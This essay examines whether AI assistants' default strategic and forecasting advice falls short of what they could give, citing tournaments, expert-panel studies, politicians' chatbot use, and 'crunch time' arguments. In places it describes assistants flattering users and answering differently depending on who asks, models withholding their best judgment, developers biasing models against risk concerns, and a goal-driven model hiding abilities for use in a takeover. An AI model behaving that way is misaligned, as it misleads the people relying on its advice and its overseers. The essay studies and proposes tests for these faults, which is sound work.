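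A published example also shows the limits of rewarding outcomes. One question, set in June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters blocked two of the pages the trained model tried to open, and it relied mostly on material about the 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement and a 2024 article on the US election. It answered 20%, no meeting took place, and it got a very good score. The reward depends only on the probability and the outcome, so a lucky guess from stale evidence gets the same reward as a well-researched forecast with the same probability. Luck averages out over thousands of questions, but a strategic adviser may have to answer a question that comes up only once.

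### Advice about business strategy

Researchers who study strategic advice usually compare a language model with experts, because they can't wait for outcomes or don't have enough of them. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, each with 60 business models. An AI wrote the business models in one study, and people submitted them to a competition in the other. The researchers varied the language model, its role and the prompt, then ranked the business models by win proportion and compared the ranking with one from human experts. According to Harvard D3, they used the Spearman correlation, which considers only the order of the business models.

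Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. This is an elicitation gap, with expert opinion as the measure of quality.

Combining a model's judgments reduces its random errors but not a bias that all the judgments share. Suppose a model picks the same business as the experts in 60% of comparisons. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 15 comparisons agrees with the experts 79% of the time. But if the model always prefers the longer description, all 15 votes have the same bias, and the majority is no better than a single vote.

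Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked several leading assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, to choose between opposing strategies on seven common business tensions. The models shared a bias, mostly preferring standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to support workers over using it to replace them, and long-term plans over short-term ones. Levina (2026) reports that, in thousands of simulations, the models chose the same trendy strategies almost uniformly, whatever the company's situation. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, which summarizes the article, detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly.

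This result is informative even without an answer key, provided that the right strategy depends on the company. A flour mill with thin margins and a luxury chocolate maker probably need different strategies, so a model that gives both the same advice is probably wrong about one of them. It is harder to tell which one, or how often the model is wrong. If standing out is the better strategy for most firms, a model that always recommends it could still be right most of the time. Managers also don't usually ask a model to choose between two labels, and the models may have picked the more attractive word without considering the company.

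Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers comparing a language model to a "freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". The bakery owner may get the same kind of advice. If an assistant tells her to build a distinctive brand and think long term, it may be repeating what business articles commonly recommend, and asking it twenty times would produce the same recommendation and make it seem more certain.

### Why strategy gives so little feedback

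In a 2024 Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden distinguishes building new technology from understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy. Building technology usually provides better feedback, because an engineer can run a program and see whether it works. It also lends itself more to precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts, and is usually less political. Finnveden notes that all four differences have exceptions. EDB-Bio is one, since models have to weigh evidence but their answers can be checked.

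Unlike a forecast, a strategic decision also can't be fully checked against the outcome. If the bakery owner opens her shop, she sees what happens to it but never what would have happened if she had kept the money, and a full answer key would need both. Researchers can compare many owners who did and didn't expand, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A government that signs a treaty doesn't have a hundred similar governments to compare itself with.

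The essay proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months to learn how to handle questions that look more than a year ahead. Researchers would instruct models to use different kinds of reasoning, see which kinds work, and use the lessons to decide what feedback to give on the long-range questions. Finnveden wants people to be able to understand these lessons. On a new subject, people can check a lesson like "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" against common sense, but they can't do that with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to score well.

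EDB-Bio gives some reason for doubt, since refinement didn't transfer even between fields of biology. But that result concerned a trained classifier's knowledge of which claims are true. Finnveden hopes to transfer methods of reasoning, which might transfer better. Researchers could test this by choosing the best method on one kind of strategic question and scoring it on another, using questions with known outcomes for both.

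Another proposal is to train models only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 3, 30 or 300 years ago. Such a model could make long-range forecasts whose outcomes people already know. Dating old web pages reliably is difficult, and the oldest cutoffs would leave too little text. Developers would have to add text written by a modern model, which could leak information about later events.

### Judging advice without an outcome

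Without outcomes to check against, researchers can judge the arguments, ask a panel of experts, or compare a model's answers with each other. Each method could provide some evidence of whether the model had a better judgment than the one it gave.

Judging an argument means asking whether its reasons support its conclusion. FutureSearch's experts did this when they found an agent that calculated a turnout above the threshold and then gave the event a 25% chance. A reader could have noticed that mismatch before the election. If an assistant lists five serious problems with the bakery plan and then says it "could well succeed", its analysis supports a lower estimate than its conclusion. When the outcome is unknown, this kind of mismatch is probably the best evidence of a withheld judgment, because the text contains both the judgment and its contradiction.

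The method works less well for choosing between two coherent arguments. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) warns that people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a new way of thinking about a problem clarifies it or merely satisfies them. Crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had this difficulty with well-written falsehoods. Training on what people find helpful could therefore make a model more persuasive instead of more accurate. Using AI judges only moves the problem, because someone must still find out whether the judges' small errors shrink or grow as later systems learn from them. Forethought suggests looking for ways to train models by having them play against themselves, where there is good reason to think that winning goes with being right, but it has no clear picture of a solution.

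Developers could at least measure the risk. The 2024 essay suggests training models to give subtly misleading advice on questions with known outcomes, then checking whether people who rely on the advice notice. If they don't, their approval of advice on questions without known outcomes is weak evidence of its quality.

Expert panels are easier to set up and can cover advice that has no single right answer. *EuroExec* (2026) gave six leading models 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, and experts spent more than 4,000 hours judging the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each question was a single prompt with no conversation or tools, so the answers are close to what the models say by default. Mistral Large solved 18.4% of the questions by the panel's standard. Answers written by a human expert reached 92.4%, but on a separate sample of 33 questions, so the two figures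 aren't directly comparable.

A panel of experts can show that a model falls short of them, but it has trouble recognising a model that is better than them. If the experts share a mistaken view, an answer that corrects it will look wrong to them. Experts also often disagree with each other. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi et al., 2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. It found frequent disagreement and concludes that a pooled score can be a fragile target. If one expert gives the bakery plan 9 out of 10 and another gives it 3, the average is 6, which matches neither expert's view.

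Agreement with a panel can also be mistaken for accuracy. When a model's combined rankings resemble those of experts, as they did for Doshi and colleagues, the match shows how well the model predicts the experts' rankings, not whether the experts picked the businesses that would succeed. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a model grading consulting advice on 500 transcripts came within one point of the average of three human graders, on a ten-point scale, 85% of the time. But the model and the humans had read the same case, conversation and marking guide, so an error in the guide would affect all their scores.

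Expert panels can still measure an elicitation gap if the same experts grade a model's default and elicited answers without knowing which is which. A higher grade for the elicited answer would show that the model can write advice the experts prefer. To show that the advice is better, researchers would also need evidence that the experts' preferences predict outcomes, perhaps from older cases with known outcomes that the model hasn't read about.

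Consistency checks can test an LLM's judgment without experts or known outcomes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how to run them on business decisions. The researchers ask an LLM which of two business models is more likely to succeed, then swap the order of the two or replace "more likely to succeed" with "more probable to succeed". They repeat each version 20 to 30 times to separate the effect of the change from random variation between answers. If the LLM's preference changes with the order, it doesn't have a stable judgment about the two.

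Some inconsistencies can also be repaired without knowing the answer. Suppose an assistant gives the bakery's second shop a 25% chance of making a profit within one year and a 20% chance of making one within two years. These can't both be right, because a shop that makes a profit in its first year has also made one within two. Replacing both figures with their average, 22.5%, improves the total squared error whatever happens:

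| What happens | Squared error, original pair | Squared error, both at 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first year | 1.2025 | 1.2013 |
| Profit in the second year only | 0.7025 | 0.6513 |
| No profit in two years | 0.1025 | 0.1013 |

The improvement is certain, but in two of the three cases it is tiny, and the corrected forecasts may still be far from the truth. An assistant that answered 50% to both questions would pass the check perfectly.

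EDB-Bio measures both consistency and accuracy, and shows that the most consistent model can be a less accurate forecaster. If a model weighs evidence properly, the order of the results shouldn't matter, and a supporting result and a matching contrary one should together move its forecast by the sum of their separate effects (assuming the two results are independent). The Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score but did worst of the three trained versions on both checks. Its combined update was off by a factor of about 2.6 in the odds, compared with less than 1.3 for the two versions that state a probability in text. The classifier also overreacted to each new result by a factor of about 2.5.

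The models in the trendslop study had the opposite fault. They gave consistent advice that ignored the company. A good check therefore has to vary details that should affect the answer, like the company's margins, as well as details that shouldn't, like the order of the options.

Researchers can also use paired questions to test for bias toward the company that built the assistant. The 2024 Forethought essay proposes comparing a model's evasiveness, tone and choice of sources on questions that differ only in whether the developer has a commercial interest in the answer. For example, researchers could describe a safety lapse at an AI company, ask whether regulators should step in, and name the assistant's own developer in one version and a rival in the other. A blunter answer about the rival would show how blunt the assistant could have been about its developer. The difference might instead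 come from what the model knows about the two companies' records, so researchers would also need to vary the record described in the question and check whether the difference remains.

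## Whether ordinary use would be enough during crunch time

In AI safety, crunch time means a short period of very fast AI progress when people make the most consequential decisions about AI. A government might have weeks to decide whether to stop a company from training a more powerful model, and the company might have days to decide whether to release one it already has. Some of the people deciding will type a question into an assistant app, much as the bakery owner did.

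The worry that this won't be good enough rests on three premises:

1. On strategic questions, a model's elicited judgment is noticeably better than its default judgment.
2. The people who make the decisions will mostly use assistants in the ordinary way.
3. The methods that close the gap will not be ready, in use and trusted in time.

If all three are true, people will decide with worse advice than the models could have given them. This will make their decisions worse only if better advice would have changed their minds. Lukas Finnveden thinks it often would. In his 2024 Forethought essay, he attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors". Hardly anyone in power wants a takeover, but he thinks many underestimate the risk. His own estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. That is one person's estimate,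 and an official who fully understands the risk may still go ahead for fear that a rival country will.

### Whether there is better strategic advice to elicit

The gap is well documented for forecasts, because researchers could score both the default and the elicited answers against what happened. For strategy, the best evidence is that a model's combined rankings of business plans tend to resemble experts' rankings, while its single evaluations are often inconsistent. This evidence shows a gap only in agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

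Assistants tend to recommend the same fashionable strategies to every company. This is a reason to distrust their default advice, but it doesn't show that the models can give better advice. If no method brings out a better answer, a minister with a team of engineers gets advice as poor as a minister with only a chat app. The first premise would then be false, but the situation during crunch time would still be bad, because better elicitation could not help.

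Finnveden uses a model trained to predict share prices to show how a real gap could arise. The model may develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer sees only a list of predicted prices. In an earlier post, *Project ideas*, Finnveden separates work that makes models more capable from work that helps people draw out abilities the models already have, and he prefers the second kind. A model with goals of its own could use abilities that people don't know about in a takeover, so drawing them out reduces that danger as well as improving the models' advice.

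Sycophancy is a stronger reason to expect a gap on strategic questions, because researchers can detect it without knowing the right answer. If an assistant praises a licensing scheme for AI developers to an official who says she designed it, but criticizes it to another who calls it a rival's proposal, at least one of them got less than its best judgment. Much strategic advice also contains forecasts, such as whether a treaty partner will comply, and the methods that improve forecasts should help with those. Nobody has shown a gap in the remaining part, weighing one course of action against another.

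### How politicians use assistants

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools for a second opinion on policy. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes the kind of questions he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, according to UNN's summary of a Guardian report, *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. His spokesman said no sensitive information went into them, only general considerations.

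Asking an assistant for the opposite view is a good habit because it invites objections that the assistant might otherwise soften. Leaving out sensitive information is also right, but it removes much of what makes Sweden's position different from another country's. An assistant that gives a flour mill and a chocolate maker the same strategy is unlikely to do better for a country it knows only in general terms. A consumer app is therefore least useful for the most important questions, because an official can't describe those to it.

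In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, answered critics on X by saying he had checked with Google's Gemini, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. The critics had said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine the bodies' independence. The article adds that before taking office Lee had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. Opposition politicians attacked him for using Gemini. His office replied that he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

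Lee's opponents also consulted the chatbot, which gave very different answers depending on who asked and about what, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Один чат-бот, два ответа* (2026). The episode looks like an accidental version of the paired tests for sycophancy, but it is weak evidence because the two sides may have received correct answers to different questions. It does show that an assistant's answer settles little when each side can get a favourable one.

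Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, was asked how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. She answered that there is no simple way to monitor for good use, and that the more powerful a person is, the more they need a network that holds power to account. She also thinks leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. A chatbot's citations don't reliably show where its answer came from, but people can still look up the sources and see whether they support it, though few may have time to do so during crunch time.

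American politicians have disclosed less. Donald Trump said aboard Air Force One in September 2026 that he uses AI but declined to say how. Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes.

Neither Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a freedom of information response described in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and suggestions of podcasts to appear on. The government says other AI tools support the work its ministers direct, and one, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review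 of the water sector. So a minister who never uses an assistant may still read a briefing that one helped write.

Staff also use the ordinary apps. A newspaper photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech, and the chatbot appeared to suggest ways to make it more emotive. The speechwriters apparently did not use the suggestions, according to LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI*.

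The public cases come from interviews, photographs and information requests, which tend to reveal politicians who are open or careless about how they use assistants. A minister whose office runs a question through a dozen research agents and grades the results would not make the news, so these cases probably exaggerate how common ordinary use is among politicians. None of them shows that an assistant's answer changed a decision. They do show that heads of government sometimes put policy questions to consumer apps, without anyone fitting corrections to the answers or repeating the question in fresh conversations.

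### Laboratory leaders, officials and the public

The leaders of AI companies are the least likely to have to rely on a model's default answers. They can use new models before anybody else, and they employ people who know how to build scaffolds. Finnveden expects AI companies and governments to have a large advantage in building these tools when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and he especially wants these two groups to make good decisions. He can't predict whether the companies will make the effort to build them. He can imagine the companies continuing to improve their models as forecasters and strategic analysts and sharing the results with other institutions, but he can also imagine them using the models almost entirely for technical research.

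A company in a race has a reason to choose technical research, since it produces the next model. It may also dislike the advice. Goldhaber points out in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that many developers have a strong incentive to subtly bias their systems against concerns about catastrophic risk. This could happen without anyone planning it. If the employees who write the training criteria find a model's warnings about AI development exaggerated, they may mark them down, and later versions will warn less. Early access doesn't protect a company's leader from this bias. Asking a competitor's model the same question might reveal it, unless the competitor's staff share the same opinions.

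Officials have staff and money, but their access to AI depends on the companies. Finnveden suspects, without much confidence, that developers should improve forecasting services elsewhere before offering them to governments, because working with governments involves so much friction. He would like a non-partisan agency to use AI to inform government decisions, or to review whether the AI systems other departments rely on are truth-seeking. He also wants opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time as governments, so that each can check the other. Both sides in the South Korean dispute had equal access, but only to an ordinary app, and they ended up with competing quotations.

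Most of the public uses the product's default settings, which for free users means a cheaper model and a button for extra reasoning. Individual users won't decide whether a company trains its next model, but they do vote, and how much attention they give a risk affects how much room politicians have to act on it. A gap that is small for any one person could matter if the same default answer reassures a billion people.

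### A delay of six to twelve months

Tournament results give a rough estimate of how far a plain assistant lags behind the same model in a good scaffold. On Metaculus, the best scaffolds led plain bots by 5 to 11 points. Plain bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, so they would need about 6 to 12 months to make up that lead. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses of these tournaments, estimates the lag at around nine months.

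Suppose crunch time begins today, good scaffolds already exist, and plain assistants keep improving at their current rate. The table shows how much of the period passes before a plain assistant forecasts as well as a scaffolded one did on the first day.

| Delay | Crunch time lasts one year | Crunch time lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 17% |
| 9 months | 75% | 25% |
| 12 months | 100% | 33% |

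If crunch time lasts one year, a nine-month delay means that someone using a plain assistant makes most of the decisions with tools worse than those available at the start. If it lasts three years, the same delay covers only the first quarter. That quarter could still matter most if early decisions, such as who controls the most capable models, are hard to reverse. The scaffolded systems would keep improving, so the plain assistant would stay about nine months behind throughout.

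If models improved three times as fast during crunch time, the nine-month delay would shrink to three. But events would probably speed up too, so an official three months behind then might miss as much as one who is nine months behind today.

A lead of 5 to 11 points is also smaller than it sounds, because on the tournament's logarithmic scale it means giving the actual outcome about 5% to 12% more probability. Where a plain bot gives 60%, a scaffolded one might give 63% to 67%. This changes a decision only if the decision's threshold lies between the two forecasts. Suppose an official will delay the release of a system if the chance of a serious accident is above 10%. Forecasts of 8% and 12% would lead to opposite decisions, but forecasts of 2% and 3% would not. The difference would add up over hundreds of decisions, but crunch time might involve only a few that matter.

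In other ways, the estimate overstates how well ordinary use would do. Metaculus's plain bots search the news, follow a prompt written for forecasting and combine five answers, which few people do when they type a question into an app. High reasoning effort also added 6.7 points to GPT-5.1's score, equivalent to about seven months of progress at the same rate. Someone with neither a scaffold nor the higher reasoning setting could be well over a year behind.

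It is unclear whether the scaffolds' advantage is growing. The best plain bot fell from second place to 18th of 173 within a year, but Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* show that it was already 14th of 134 in autumn 2025. The 14th and 18th places are both just outside the top tenth, so the decline may have stopped. Bot makers could also switch to newer models during the spring season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4, whereas the best plain bot used the older GPT-5.1, so part of their lead probably came from a newer model and not a better scaffold.

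### Why the forecasting estimate may not apply to strategy

The estimate's two numbers, how much scaffolds help and how fast the default improves, come from forecasting questions, which can be checked against outcomes. Nobody has measured either one for strategy. If scaffolds helped with strategic advice as much as they help with forecasts, but the default improved only a third as fast, a nine-month delay would become 27 months. That is longer than a one-year crunch time and three quarters of a three-year one. If scaffolds didn't improve strategic advice, there would be no delay, because the default advice would already be as good.

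Models could plausibly improve more slowly at strategy, because developers train them hardest where a program or an outcome can check the answer. But strategy may differ less from other tasks than it seems to. Much of it is gathering evidence, comparing arguments, noticing contradictions and estimating how likely various results are, and models already do all of these to some extent. They have also improved at parts of programming that no test fully checks, such as writing code that other people can follow. Strategic advice may improve through the same general gains, without dedicated training.

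Tournament questions also differ from the ones decision-makers would ask. A typical one from spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, which a bot can research in public sources. During crunch time, a company's leaders would want to know whether their safety team will finish a test on schedule, or whether a new safeguard will hold. *AI forecasting in 2026* found no benchmark that tests bots on an organisation's internal questions with its internal documents, and warns that bots could be notably worse at these questions because most models learn first from public data. Access to private information could also make a scaffold much more valuable than it is in a tournament, where every bot can read the same news.

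Decision-makers also usually ask conditional questions, and AI systems have done worse on these than on ordinary ones. An assistant that accurately forecasts whether a government will regulate AI may not help that government much in deciding whether to do so.

### What better models will fix by default

Ordinary use might be enough because chat assistants' default performance has improved quickly. FutureSearch's specialized forecaster was only slightly ahead of an agent running Claude Opus 5, but well ahead of one running that model's predecessor. If plain agents keep gaining at that rate, someone who waits a few months will get most of what the specialized forecaster offered. Companies also earn money by making their products more accurate, and the people who make the largest decisions can pay for whatever the products lack.

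The relevant comparison for an official may also be with the advice available without AI. Human advisers flatter, hedge and follow fashions too. An assistant that is better than the usual briefing improves decisions even if it falls far short of what the model could do. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But in the medical trial, people with assistants did no better than a control group, so a capable model doesn't guarantee a better-informed person.

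Finnveden's essay gives two tests for which problems need deliberate work. He wants work that will still matter years later, so he recommends avoiding problems that more computing power will solve anyway. This relies on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that general methods using more computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. He also recommends avoiding problems that companies already have strong commercial reasons to solve. The table applies both tests to the losses of judgment that researchers have measured. The entries in its last column are guesses about incentives.

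| Loss | Do newer models reduce it? | Do companies gain by reducing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Details lost over several messages | Partly: the average loss fell from 39% to 33% | Yes, users notice wrong answers |
| Inaccurate short-term forecasts | Yes, by about 0.9 tournament points a month | Yes, investors pay for accuracy |
| Agreement with the user | Unevenly: some models rarely accept false claims, but current ones often flatter under ordinary instructions | Partly, because users like agreement |
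| Wording that doesn't match confidence | Little sign of it: leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 | Weakly, because few users can check |
| Poor strategic advice | Unknown, since no agreed measure exists | Weakly, because customers can't easily tell |

The top two rows support the optimists. A special prompt or scaffold for short-term forecasts may be obsolete within a year, and Finnveden considers such quick gains mostly irrelevant in the long run. He still sees some value in building these tools, because the builders learn skills and a working system shows leaders what is possible. Waiting looks least safe in the bottom three rows, which include the losses that most resemble the difference between a candid adviser and a pleasing one.

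The projects he favours include experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify, and using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. He thinks computing power helps with the forecasting questions, but that companies have less reason to study how people reach correct views on politics or philosophy. The record on scaffolds since he wrote this in 2024 is short. A plain bot won the early 2025 Metaculus tournament, and good scaffolds began to make a clear difference only that autumn.

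FutureSearch has evidence that a scaffold can still add something to a strong model from mid-2026. It gives its agents relevant findings from a library of about 52,000, and reports that accuracy gains have not levelled off as the library grows. On average, Opus 5 saw 38.6 candidate findings per question and judged 8.9 of them both relevant and new, so its own research had missed things that the library contained. The effects on individual forecasts were modest. Of the forecasts that moved, half moved by two percentage points or less, and only 3.6% of questions moved by more than ten. FutureSearch sells forecasts and is reporting on its own product, but a company would not choose to advertise such small moves.

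### Tools that are quick to build and slow to trust

The premise that the methods won't be ready in time is weak for forecasting, because they are already cheap enough for any ministry to afford. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the fifteen best prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 on each question, and that some of the ten best had taken their makers less than 40 hours to build. In spring 2026, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots.

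Building such tools might become even easier during crunch time. Forethought argues in its 2026 article on automated research that AI systems will do a growing share of the designing, programming and testing, so anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining constraints would be computing power, which favours rich organisations, whether people adopt and trust the right tools, and ground truth, meaning some way to tell whether a tool's answers are good.

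These constraints affect different tools differently. Forethought thinks automated research can improve forecasting without severe trouble, since forecasts can be checked against outcomes and a good record earns trust. It worries more about tools that judge which claims are misinformation, because one that gained wide trust without deserving it would have great influence and be hard to displace. It worries most about conceptual research, such as clarifying what a confusing question means, because people are poor judges of whether a clarification is right. Strategy requires both forecasting and conceptual work, so an automated strategic adviser could be excellent at forecasting while its conceptual work only sounded good.

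Better human judgment could help with the conceptual half, but Forethought notes that relying on it would hold the work back disproportionately as the rest speeds up. It therefore suggests starting now on tasks that run at human speed, such as collecting people's judgments of what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' discussions to train systems that might later do their work. A company that waited until crunch time to start might lack the data even if it had the computing power to use it.

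A track record also takes time. In spring 2026 Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval extended 3.62 points on either side. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To show that a lead of 1.25 points was real, Metaculus would therefore need about

99 × (3.62 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

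This would take more than two years at the pace of that season, when the professionals answered 99 questions in a little over three months. Organisers could speed it up by recruiting more people or asking more questions at once, and a larger lead would show sooner. But if a system appeared at the start of a one-year crunch time, it would be hard to show by the end of that year that it was slightly better than the best human forecasters. Questions about strategy produce even fewer results that can be counted.

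People can also trust a tool too easily. Forethought warns that an early but mediocre tool could become entrenched, especially if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals. A developer with an agenda could design a tool to do this. To make that harder, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to audit such tools by examining how they work and measuring what they do. It also suggests that organisations without the money to build tools could evaluate other people's and publish the results. But it favours getting early versions into use, because people take time to become familiar with them. These aims conflict, but some tool will have the advantage of being first whether or not cautious people take part, so Forethought doubts that early development makes a bad outcome more likely.

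Finnveden gives another reason to start before anyone needs the answers. People may agree to give an AI method's conclusions some weight while they don't yet know which side of a controversy it will support. Once they know, those it contradicts have a reason to call it unreliable. South Korea's dispute is a small example, since everybody knew which side Gemini's answer supported by the time Lee cited it.

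Organizations have a poor record of adopting forecasting methods, even ones that work. Some companies have tried running internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, these markets failed because of their technical burden, the difficulty of writing good questions, the time needed to maintain them and the social disruption they caused. The paper expects AI to reduce these problems, and says the main obstacle for forecasting bots is now product design rather than accuracy. Officials would not have to learn a new method if forecasts appeared automatically in the documents where they already plan their work.

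Finnveden thinks AI forecasters will spread more easily than human ones did. Forecasting was never useful enough to let outsiders beat experienced professionals, who were slow to change their habits. AI developers already measure performance with numbers, and their systems will eventually have other advantages that give organisations a reason to switch. He does not claim to know when, and in *Project ideas* he calls it unclear whether AI will become good at analysing the problems of advanced AI before or after it acquires the abilities that cause them. If it becomes good at this analysis only afterwards, better product design cannot get the analysis to people in time.

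### Advisers that might recommend slowing down

Goldhaber's concern extends beyond individual decisions to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. He argues that if an explosion really is dangerous, advisers would recommend avoiding it and people could coordinate on this advice, provided three conditions hold. People must turn to the advisers and trust them. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth. Their methods must also be similar enough that different people and advisers can rely on one another's reasoning.

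He describes two ways this could work. In one, almost everyone has a truthful adviser, and the advisers explain that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion. Everyone knows that the others are hearing much the same thing, which creates overwhelming public support for a halt. In the other, governments consult advisers that help them see which agreements would be stable, so that no country attacks or races ahead because it has misread the others.

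Ordinary use today would not meet these conditions. Many people already trust their assistants, but an assistant that adjusts its answer to the person asking can't give everyone the same reasons. A worried parent and an enthusiastic investor might each hear their own opinion back in better words, and neither could assume the other had heard the same advice. Sycophancy therefore does more damage to Goldhaber's public scenario than to a single minister's decision, because the scenario depends on agreement between people who start out disagreeing.

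Goldhaber lists this objection along with several others. It may be too hard to check whether advice is wise, and many groups will claim to build truthful AI without doing so. Relying on advisers could gradually take decisions away from people. Trustworthy advisers may also take much longer to build than smarter models, so the smarter models would arrive first. He still thinks there is a good chance of making it work, because trust depends on practices such as evaluation and auditing, which people can choose to set up.

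He insists that nobody should build an adviser to argue for a particular policy, because people would stop trusting it once they learned that its developers had fixed the conclusion. This rules out training a model either to oppose an intelligence explosion or to play down the risk, since an adviser that always recommended a pause would be as uninformative as one that never did.

Researchers could test for both faults without knowing which policy is right. They would describe two versions of the same situation to an assistant, one in which safety research is keeping up with new capabilities and one in which it has fallen far behind, and ask whether to continue development. They would then repeat both versions with a company's chief executive, a minister and a member of the public as the person asking. A good adviser's recommendation should depend heavily on the state of the safety research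 and hardly at all on who is asking.
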